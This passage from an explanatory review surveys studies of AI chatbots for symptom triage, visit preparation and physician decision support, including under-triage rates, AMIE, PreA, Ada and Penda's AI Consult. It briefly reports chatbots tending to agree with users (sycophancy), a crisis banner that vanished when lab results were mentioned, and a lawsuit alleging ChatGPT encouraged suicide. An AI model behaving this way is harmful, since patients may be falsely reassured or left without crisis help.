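*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 60 vignettes: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study varied how the case was worded and whether the model had to answer with a letter. When models answered in free text, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decided which letter the advice matched.

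| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the 4 emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The under-triage rate therefore ranged from 17% to 50% for the same models and four emergencies. In the patient-style wording with free text, every response counted as under-triage had recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, but many also included more urgent advice. For the patient with possible ketoacidosis and no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The AI judges had to reduce this advice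 to a single letter, and they often chose the less urgent one.

It would be wrong, then, to quote 52% as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT misses. But OpenAI's objection doesn't fully explain the result. Free text alone did not improve the models' advice, and with patient-style wording it made the scores slightly worse. In every format, the models recommended less urgent care than the emergency department most of the time for the asthma patient without test results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' own physician did not agree that this patient needed the emergency department, so part of the disagreement is between doctors.

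The researchers tested the models through a programming interface because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work. They sent only one message per case. They think the most important experiment still missing from this research is one in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers.

### Leading questions

Several people in the Oxford experiment asked the chatbot closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" Such questions narrow what the model is likely to discuss. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. The man who blames gardening for his calf pain may ask whether gardening can cause a sore calf, and a truthful answer is yes.

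Ramaswamy and colleagues tested something similar with vignettes in which friends or family played down the symptoms. In cases with only one right answer, the remark made no significant difference. In borderline cases, the advice differed from the baseline in 13.3% of responses with the remark and 3.3% without it. They describe this as anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first idea one hears. But only 21 of the 40 changes were toward less urgent care, so the model wasn't simply agreeing with the friends or family. The result suggests that irrelevant remarks can change the advice in borderline cases, but it is weaker evidence about sycophancy. The test also used other people's opinions, whereas patients more often bring a theory of their own.

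Users can also misjudge how confident a chatbot is in its answer. ChatGPT Health had to state its confidence in each response, and that confidence averaged 79% when its triage was right and 76% when it was wrong.

### Chatbots that ask before they answer

Many of these problems would shrink if the chatbot asked better questions, but general models often skip this step. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on cases adapted from existing collections of medical conversations. The model receives the facts of each case in up to three stages. At each stage, it should either ask for more information or recommend self-care, a non-urgent visit, or urgent care.

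The models scored between 31 and 50 out of 100 on a scale that gives equal weight to the four actions. A short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do raised the scores to between 47 and 63. Even with this instruction, when the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the answers did that. The models usually recommended some kind of care too early.

In May 2026, Hua and colleagues also told ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply began with advice to sit down and drink water, then gave a long list of reasons to call 911, and asked questions only in the last paragraph. All of it was reasonable, but a dizzy person could easily stop reading before the questions. One weakness of the benchmark is that GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and also classified the answers. People checked flagged cases, but not every one.

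Real patients seem to get better diagnoses from a chatbot that interviews them first. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms to one of five chatbots between June 2025 and April 2026. The basic version was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which talked about health and listed possible diagnoses but let users decide what to mention. Two versions asked standard medical-history questions, such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse. The other two chose their own questions.

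The researchers could check the results for people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis. The versions with standard questions included that diagnosis among their first five suggestions in 77.5% of cases, and those that chose their own questions did so in 72.1%. This difference was not statistically significant, but all four interviewing versions did significantly better than the basic one. This evidence is useful because the users described their own symptoms in their own words, which the Oxford participants could not do.

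It's less clear that the interviews led to better decisions. Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, but the Oxford users often saw the right condition and did not choose it. Only 1,228 people reported a diagnosis, and some may have known it before they opened the app. Anyone who trusted the chatbot and stayed home would be missing from that group. The study also came from Google, which makes Gemini and owns Fitbit.

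People don't seem to mind when a chatbot asks them questions before it answers. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared a chatbot that asks for context with the model it was built on. They preferred the chatbot that asked, and found it more helpful and more efficient, even though its answer took longer.

### Evidence of harm from real use

It is much harder to find out how often chatbots hurt people. When *Nature Medicine*'s editors asked Ramaswamy and colleagues for data on how people use ChatGPT Health, the researchers replied that none were available for their evaluation. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of whether people would follow a chatbot's advice on symptoms mostly measured their intentions, and few observed whether they went to a doctor.

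Individual cases show both harm and benefit. One man developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about how to remove chloride, which is part of table salt, from his diet. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) estimates from the dates that he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both long out of date. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study based on patients' diaries, describes a woman who sought care promptly after two chatbots urged her to have her ear examined immediately. These cases don't show how often either outcome occurs, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well or badly.

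A chatbot's failure could be most serious for suicidal users. OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Medical Economics, and at least one lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of encouraging suicide. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line number. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this feature with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without lab results or other findings, and the banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms, but never when normal lab results were added.

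A reply can address the danger even when the banner is missing. In the psychiatric cases with a single right answer, only one in 64 of ChatGPT Health's responses under-triaged the patient. Still, normal blood tests have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line, so a banner that disappears when they are mentioned is a poor safeguard. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* notes that the study captured a single point in time and that the team plans to test updated versions.

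### What a better chatbot could fix

Better software could fix much of this. A chatbot can ask how a headache began before suggesting a cause, and it can put the most urgent instruction first. OpenAI can make the crisis banner respond to what the user wrote about suicide, whatever else is in the message. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs care, GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable advice in 90% of cases in a single run. The change required no new training.

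Developers would still have to test such changes on people, because neither exam questions nor simulated patients revealed the problems in Oxford. They should also measure what users decide to do. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), for example, people who used a structured chatbot more often felt ready for their appointment, but feeling ready is different from choosing the right level of care.

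A better chatbot might get the man with the sore calf to hospital without a physical examination. It would need to ask how suddenly the breathlessness began and whether anything else hurt, and then tell him to call an ambulance. Other decisions depend on a measurement. A person with diabetes who feels sick and thirsty may need a ketone test to know whether this is an emergency, and a more intelligent chatbot still couldn't supply the result. Breda and colleagues cite estimates that a patient's history provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses, which leaves many that need an examination or a test. Measurements can also spare people a visit, as the drop in over-triage from 95% to 34% suggests.

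Patients can keep some of this equipment at home. A patient with asthma can use a peak flow meter to measure how fast they can breathe out, then type the result into the chat. A blood gas test or a CT scan still requires a clinic.

Follow-up is harder to automate. In 60% of the free-text answers in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or watch for, such as chest tightness that returns within four hours. This is often good advice, and doctors give it too, but it fails if the patient falls asleep, misreads the sign or becomes too ill to act. A chatbot can message the patient four hours later to check in, but if the patient doesn't reply, someone has to phone or visit.

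## Can a chatbot prepare the patient and the physician before a visit?

A patient who already has an appointment needs less from a chatbot, because the physician will examine him, order tests and arrange the follow-up. The chatbot can concentrate on his history and questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* summarizes research from before the current chatbots that links good preparation to more accurate diagnoses and to patients sticking to their treatment. Physicians could use the help, since they often miss important parts of the history and interrupt patients within seconds, according to evidence that Brodeur and colleagues cite.

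A chatbot can prepare for a visit just by collecting facts for the physician, or it can also tell the patient what might be wrong. The second approach gives the patient a medical opinion before a clinician has reviewed it. AMIE did both in the Boston study, which is still the most detailed test of this arrangement with real patients.

### The Boston clinic study

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 100 patients, each with a single complaint, completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before their visit. The researchers excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Two people had to drop out mid-chat because they had booked for another reason but really wanted to discuss an excluded concern.

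Before naming any diagnoses, AMIE summarized what it had understood and asked the patient to correct it. It worded the diagnoses tentatively, with disclaimers. If the patient asked for next steps, it suggested some to raise with the physician. The physician's copy of the transcript included the list of diagnoses.

A physician other than the one who would see the patient supervised each chat live. No supervisor had to stop a chat because of danger, distress, potential harm or a patient's request. Supervisors ruled out one possible emergency, told one patient when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as a future one.

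Supervisors also spoke with every patient straight after the chat, with instructions to answer concerns and correct any errors they had noticed. This matters for interpreting the results because, although Boston's patients had an AI's list of diagnoses for up to five days, a doctor had watched the AI produce it and had a chance to correct it before the patients logged off.

The supervisor may also account for some of the rise in patients' trust in AI, because patients talked to the supervisor before answering the trust questionnaire for the second time. That questionnaire measured how useful and how worrying patients find AI in general. Fewer than half of patients felt that AMIE itself would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

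### AMIE's diagnoses and plans

Of the 100 patients, 98 attended their appointment. Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output determined a final diagnosis from the patient's records, including later test results and specialists' notes. That diagnosis, or one very close to it, was first on AMIE's list for 56% of these patients, among the first three for 75%, and among the first seven for 90%.

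A physician who reads the whole list would therefore usually find the right answer on it, but a patient who remembers only the first item would be wrong 44% of the time.

The final diagnosis is also an imperfect standard, because a test confirmed it in only 46 of the 98 cases. In the other 52, the internists relied on the judgment of clinicians. Some of those clinicians had read AMIE's list before the visit, so part of the agreement may come from AMIE's influence on them. AMIE was somewhat less accurate in the cases with a confirming test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

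Eight physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. Three of the eight rated each case, without knowing which work was AMIE's. The researchers had cut the two lists of diagnoses to the same length and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to put the plans into a common format.

| Number of cases in which raters preferred... | The clinician | Neither | AMIE |
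|---|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | 18 | 67 | 13 |
| Management plan | 26 | 47 | 25 |

The raters found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate the plans were, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE had to consider more possibilities, and so proposed more work, because it could not examine patients or read their medical records. The clinicians could do both, and many of them also had AMIE's transcript. Because they may have read it, the similar ratings for safety and appropriateness don't show how either would have done without the other.

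### What 100 supervised chats cannot show

Every patient in the study used AMIE. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether patients recovered sooner, got the right diagnosis faster or needed fewer visits than they would have without AMIE. Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), acknowledges that the study does not support claims about AMIE's effectiveness and says that larger, controlled studies will follow.

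A hundred chats are also too few to detect rare harms. If one chat in 1,000 went badly enough for a supervisor to stop it, the chance of no stops in 100 chats would be about 90% (0.999^100). Even if the true rate were 3 in 100, that chance would be about 5% (0.97^100). So the result rules out frequent stops, but a clinic that ran thousands of these chats a year could still have dozens. These rates also apply only to patients like those in the study, none of whom turned out to need emergency care.

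The study also doesn't show how safe AMIE would be without the supervisor. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which probably made them less likely to test the chatbot or argue with it using things they had read online. The count of stops includes only the problems that a supervisor noticed and thought serious enough to interrupt.

Live supervision requires a second physician for every chat, and Boston's supervisors had to help some patients with passwords, microphones and screen sharing. Chats with older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories.

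The safeguard also required patients to share their screen from a laptop or desktop computer, so the study excluded anyone who had only a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but about half of the participants were under 50. The requirement therefore kept out some of the people who might have gained most from a careful history. A clinic could save money by having a nurse watch several chats at once or having a physician read each transcript the same day, but the Boston study tested neither.

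### What physicians did with the summaries

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those surveys, they reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. Those patients may have arrived with a list of diagnoses in mind that their doctor had not seen. This seems fixable, since research staff had to email each transcript by hand, and a chatbot built into the clinic's records system could deliver it automatically.

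Clinicians called the preparation helpful in 75% of the other 44 surveys and somewhat harmful in one. In 57%, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The ten who saw the most participants also gave interviews. They compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said they spent less of the visit gathering facts and more of it checking them. Some clinicians found it inefficient to review the same patient twice, once when the summary arrived and again when they prepared for clinic.

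Unlike the Boston study, a large Chinese trial had a control group. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned patients at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot called PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or go straight to their specialist. PreA ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The chatbot took a history, suggested one to three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and wrote a report for the specialist. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

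| Average time | Without PreA | With PreA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patient uses the chatbot | – | 3.5 minutes |
| Specialist reads the report | 4 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Consultation | 4.4 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

The specialist saved about a minute per patient, and the patient spent about two minutes more in total. In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, Basu (2026) describes this as partly a shift of effort onto patients. He also doubts that a shorter visit is better when the usual visit lasts only four minutes. The trial did not check the diagnoses against a reliable standard or count harms.

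Patients who used PreA rated the ease of communication with the specialist at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for those who did not. This is encouraging because shorter visits could feel rushed, but the patients knew they had used a new tool, which may have raised their ratings. The specialists' ratings are weaker evidence because the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Specialists scored those reports at 1.73 for help in coordinating care and PreA's reports at 3.69.

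### Ada and the choice of where to go

Preparation can also help people choose the right kind of visit. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,470 adults who used the symptom checker Ada between November 2023 and October 2024. They used it through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Ada's report lists likely conditions with their probabilities and recommends a level of care.

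Before the assessment and again after reading the report, users said where they planned to seek care. The app offered services to book, such as a video consultation, only after the second answer. The researchers found out what people actually did from CUF's records over the next 14 days, or by email. Three CUF physicians, who knew neither Ada's advice nor the users' plans, judged which level of care each person had needed. The table covers people who did not end up in the emergency department.

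| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before using Ada | 30.0% | 59.2% | 10.7% |
| Plan after reading the report | 35.3% | 59.5% | 5.2% |
| Care they actually sought | 64.4% | 35.6% | – |

The report helped some undecided people decide, but the share of unsuitable plans did not change. Ada's advice on urgency was right in 77% of these cases, but as in the Oxford experiment, correct advice often did not lead to a better plan. Part of the reason may be that 57% of all users still planned to see a specialist after reading the report.

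Most of the improvement came after users could see which appointments they could book. Visits to primary care rose well above what people had planned, and visits to specialists fell. Making it easy to book a suitable appointment may have helped more than the list of conditions, but Cotte and colleagues cannot separate the two effects because they did not record who clicked on what. They also had no control group, and some people would have changed their plans anyway as they got better or worse.

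Among the people whose behavior the researchers could trace, 13% planned to seek emergency care before using Ada and 21% eventually did, although the paper's discussion mentions a reduction in emergency visits. The increase may have been warranted. Physicians considered 72% of the emergency visits they reviewed appropriate, and more than half of the patients who made those appropriate visits had not planned to go.

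Another 37 people had planned to seek emergency care but went elsewhere. The physicians could review 29 of them and agreed that 27 had not needed emergency care. Of the remaining two, one had pneumonia and the other had a suspected wrist fracture. Ada had recommended emergency care to both, but they saw a different kind of doctor instead.

All these figures come from a narrow group. CUF invited 33,746 people, and participants had to agree to share their report with a CUF physician, which favored people who already wanted to see one. The researchers could trace the next steps of only 721 participants, and they could not judge the decisions of the 50 who stayed at home. Ada employs six of the eleven authors, although statisticians at CUF audited the analysis.

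### Anchoring, worry and lost time

The main argument against naming diagnoses before a visit is that it can anchor both the patient and the doctor. If the man with the sore calf arrives believing he has a chest infection, he may describe his cough in detail and leave out his leg, and a doctor who has read the same suggestion may not ask about it.

Tao and colleagues looked for signs of this among physicians. They trained a program to tell the notes of doctors who had received PreA's reports from those of doctors who had not, and it did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the AI's conclusions. Basu replies that failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than observing which suggestions doctors accepted, changed or rejected. His objection is convincing, especially because many doctors left parts of their notes blank.

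The doctors' own answers also suggest that PreA had some influence on their decisions. Of the 72 who found it useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. They probably wouldn't value those suggestions if they never acted on them. Such influence can be good if the suggestions are right.

AMIE can make a similar mistake. Brodeur and colleagues examined its internal reasoning during the Boston chats, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade its list of diagnoses after each turn. The list improved as the patient told AMIE more in chats that ended with the right diagnosis at the top, but in chats that ended with the wrong one, it was about as accurate at the end as at the start. AMIE's confidence rose in both kinds of chat, so neither the patient nor the physician could use it to spot a bad list. PreA gives evidence against each diagnosis, which might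 help by reminding the reader that the first one could be wrong, but the trial did not test this feature separately.

There is less evidence about whether the chatbot makes patients anxious. The supervisors in Boston feared that AMIE might reinforce health anxiety and noted that it produced long lists of possible causes in complicated cases. A patient with a headache who reads seven of them may worry about an unlikely one. But the clinicians who saw these patients thought that a personalized explanation had made them less anxious than patients who bring in bits of information from online searches. Both views are impressions from interviews, and the patient questionnaires covered AI and the quality of the chat, not anxiety.

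Correcting a chatbot also takes time. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT is showing up in patient appointments, healthcare providers report* warns that clinicians may have to spend part of the visit resetting the conversation. A clinic's own chatbot has an advantage over ChatGPT used at home, because the physician can read where the patient's idea came from. Consultations were shorter in Tao and colleagues' study, which suggests that corrections do not usually use up the time saved, at least in busy hospitals where doctors have little time to make them.

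A chatbot can also steer patients without getting any facts wrong. *Directional AI Advice* reports a field experiment at a Chinese hospital that randomized patients' access to a chatbot before their visit. The chatbot routinely cautioned against medications. That might be sensible for someone who expects antibiotics for a cold, but a patient who needs a blood thinner for a clot could arrive reluctant to take it, and his doctor would have to spend the visit persuading him.

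*Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026) is a registered field experiment on how physicians respond when patients share diagnostic suggestions in online consultations. Another registered trial, *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, examines how an intake tool affects efficiency and the quality of doctors' decisions.

### Collecting facts without naming diagnoses

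A clinic can avoid some of these risks by having the chatbot only collect the patient's history. *PCP-Bot* (Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice chatbot that interviews patients and writes a short summary for the physician. Clinicians rated the summaries favorably and found longer ones more useful, but found them less relevant when the patient had talked for longer. The cases were simulated, so the study is evidence that doctors like such summaries, but it could not test whether they improve patients' health.

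If a chatbot didn't show patients its diagnoses, some patients would miss the chance to think about the possibilities in advance and prepare questions. Xu, a researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, proposes a compromise in which the AI helps patients arrive ready to discuss what they have noticed, what they have learned, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. A chatbot could do most of this without ranking any diagnoses. It could also send a list of possible diagnoses only to the physician, or show the list to the patient only after a physician approves it.

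None of these studies compared patients who received a list of diagnoses with patients who only answered questions, so nobody knows how much of the benefit depends on the list. The most plausible benefits for patients, a fuller history and a better-organized visit, don't seem to require one. Until someone runs that comparison, a chatbot that only collects facts is the safer choice for a clinic without a live supervisor.

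But collecting facts also involves judgment. AMIE chose its questions based on the diagnoses it was considering, as a good doctor does. If it had settled on a chest infection early, it might never have asked the man about his leg, and a physician who relied on the summary instead of asking her own questions would have missed the leg problem too.

A chatbot that only collects facts also needs an exception for emergencies. Suppose it does ask about the leg and correctly records the man's sudden breathlessness and painful calf, but his appointment is four days away. It hasn't falsely reassured him, but it hasn't warned him either, and the summary may sit unread until the morning of his visit. It should tell him to call an ambulance and alert the clinic at the same time. This will sometimes send people to hospital for a strained muscle, but with these symptoms, an unnecessary trip is a much smaller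 mistake than waiting.

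## Do physicians decide better when the AI advises only them?

A clinic can also show the AI's opinion only to the physician, who is free to overrule it before the patient hears anything. Judging this arrangement requires comparing physicians who have the AI with physicians who don't, to see whether the AI helps, and with the AI alone, to see whether the physician helps. Physicians might give better advice with the AI than without it, but still worse advice than the AI would have given alone.

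### Two trials with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six written cases. Each case was drawn from a real patient and included the history, examination and first test results. All the physicians could use search engines and medical reference works, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The researchers also ran each case through GPT-4 three times themselves.

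A second trial led by Goh, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested management decisions, such as which tests to order and how to treat the patient. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians worked through up to five cases in which information came in stages, as it does in practice. Experts had agreed on which answers deserved points.

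| | Diagnosis trial (median score) | Management trial (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |

In the diagnosis trial, access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to physicians' scores. The estimated gain was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8, so a modest benefit is still possible. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than physicians with or without access to it.

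That 92% is a little less impressive than it looks. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), which reused the scoring scheme, reports that only four of the scheme's 19 points were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. The other 15 rewarded plausible alternatives and the evidence for and against them, which GPT-4 can write out in seconds and a hurried physician may leave incomplete. GPT-4 "alone" also had human help. Clinicians had already questioned and examined the patients and chosen which findings to include, and the researchers had refined their instructions to the model. A chatbot talking to the man with the sore calf would start without this help.

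In the management trial, physicians scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 after statistical adjustment, but no higher than GPT-4 alone. Part of the gain came from longer answers, and it fell to 3.7 points once the researchers adjusted for length. Physicians also lost no points for wrong answers. The researchers rated potential harm separately and judged it severe for 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it. GPT-4 seems to have helped physicians think of more good ideas without making them less likely to propose a dangerous one. Physicians using GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case.

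Physicians who had GPT-4 in the management trial also did better on that trial's diagnostic questions, scoring 56.8% versus 45.8% for those without it. This makes it hard to conclude that GPT-4 helped with treatment but not with diagnosis. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the two results may differ because of the tasks, the scoring, the information available, or how physicians used the model.

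### Why adding a physician can lower the score

Physicians who could read GPT-4's answers did not score close to 92%. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

Inexperience with LLMs may have contributed at first. Eight of the 50 physicians had never used an LLM, and nobody taught them how to prompt one. Physicians who used LLMs more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while the rest gained nothing, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

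But a similar gap appeared in 2026, when physicians were more used to AI. A later, expanded version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reports a randomized study from April 2026 with 101 physicians, nearly half of whom already used AI daily or often. The cases were based on questions that primary care physicians at Stanford had sent to specialists. Each physician answered two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. Appropriate recommendations raised the score and inappropriate or missing ones lowered it, with much more weight on errors that could cause severe harm. Physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than many AI systems alone.

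The transcripts suggest that physicians missed some of the benefit of GPT-5.4 because they made little use of it. Those who used it exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Others never opened the chat. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's. So the physicians had good ideas that were missing from the model's answers. This is some of the best evidence that a physician can improve on a strong AI, but nobody wrote those combined plans. The scoring also ignored cost and inconvenience, so it may favor long plans that a real patient would struggle to complete.

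Physicians also have to decide which suggestions to believe. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% without an LLM to 82.6% with one. But when a physician was wrong and the LLM was right, the physician adopted the correct advice only 64.3% of the time. A supporting citation raised that rate from 34% to 77%, but it also made physicians much more likely to accept wrong advice. They seem to have treated the citation more as a reason to trust the answer than as something to check.

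Physicians who distrust an AI's advice can gain nothing from it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study in which an AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of 227 radiologists, yet the radiologists did no better on average with its help. They gave its output too little weight, a problem known as automation neglect. The AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, whose team ran the study, therefore proposes that the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and that radiologists read the rest, seeing its output only when they are unsure.

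### Redesigning the collaboration

Everett and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the tool. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to produce its own assessment, compare it with the physician's, and explain where the two agreed and disagreed. The study used the cases and scoring from the 2024 diagnosis trial.

Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. Those who wrote down their own answers first averaged 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly more than the physicians who used it. Some of the rise from 75% to 82% may have come from taking a second look at the case, but that can't explain the 85% averaged by physicians who saw the AI's opinion first. The AI's second opinion improved the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases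 and lowered it in 12.

Physicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can't anchor on it, but in this study the AI anchored on theirs. Its instructions required an independent analysis, yet when the physician had gone first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When the AI went first, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician working alone in only 3% of cases. A second opinion requested this way may therefore just repeat the physician's own. Developers could probably fix this by having the AI analyze the case before it receives the physician's answer, then showing the analysis afterwards.

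Other trials also found that AI helps physicians. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their first three in 75% of consultations with the AI and 65% without it. The benefit may be largest for physicians who know least about the problem. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that AI support raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among physicians who were not stroke specialists, while expert specialists did not improve significantly.

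Occasionally, a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students using an LLM diagnosed more accurately than students without one, and more accurately than the LLM alone. According to the paper, few studies have shown this.

The AI's partner could also be another AI. Wu and colleagues had models review each other's plans, which improved the scores if a strong model made the final decision. Teams of models from different companies did better than a single model that reviewed its own work, probably because they made different mistakes. This review takes little of anyone's time, but neither model can examine the patient.

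### AI Consult in Nairobi

Written cases can't show whether patients benefit. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, so the results may not apply to physicians. Penda's earlier software used decision trees, which could not handle the variety of patients.

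Its newer tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the notes the clinician types during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one, and offers written advice. Clinicians don't have to ask for the advice, so it can reach those who would never open the chat, and they are free to ignore it. If a clinician diagnosed the breathless man with a chest infection, a tool like this could show a red alert, provided the notes mentioned his calf.

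Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, and that she credits AI Consult with helping her recognize a possible heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The AI could not have heard the whoosh, so the diagnosis required both Njeri's examination and the AI's advice.

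*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so clinicians with the tool would make 84 diagnostic errors for every 100 made without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, partnered with Penda on the study.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. From April to July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

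Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but this was not statistically significant. Adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Treatment failure was also rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement.

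Expert reviewers preferred the records of clinicians who had AI Consult. The odds that they rated the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Better records may not mean better care, because clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into them. The trial found no significant difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. The LLM cost about four cents per patient, consultations took about as long as before, and the reviewers did not attribute any serious harm to it.

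Clinicians often did not act fully on serious warnings. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that they did not write down, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. But many patients would probably have received better care if the clinician had followed the alert.

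### Virtual urgent care at Cedars-Sinai

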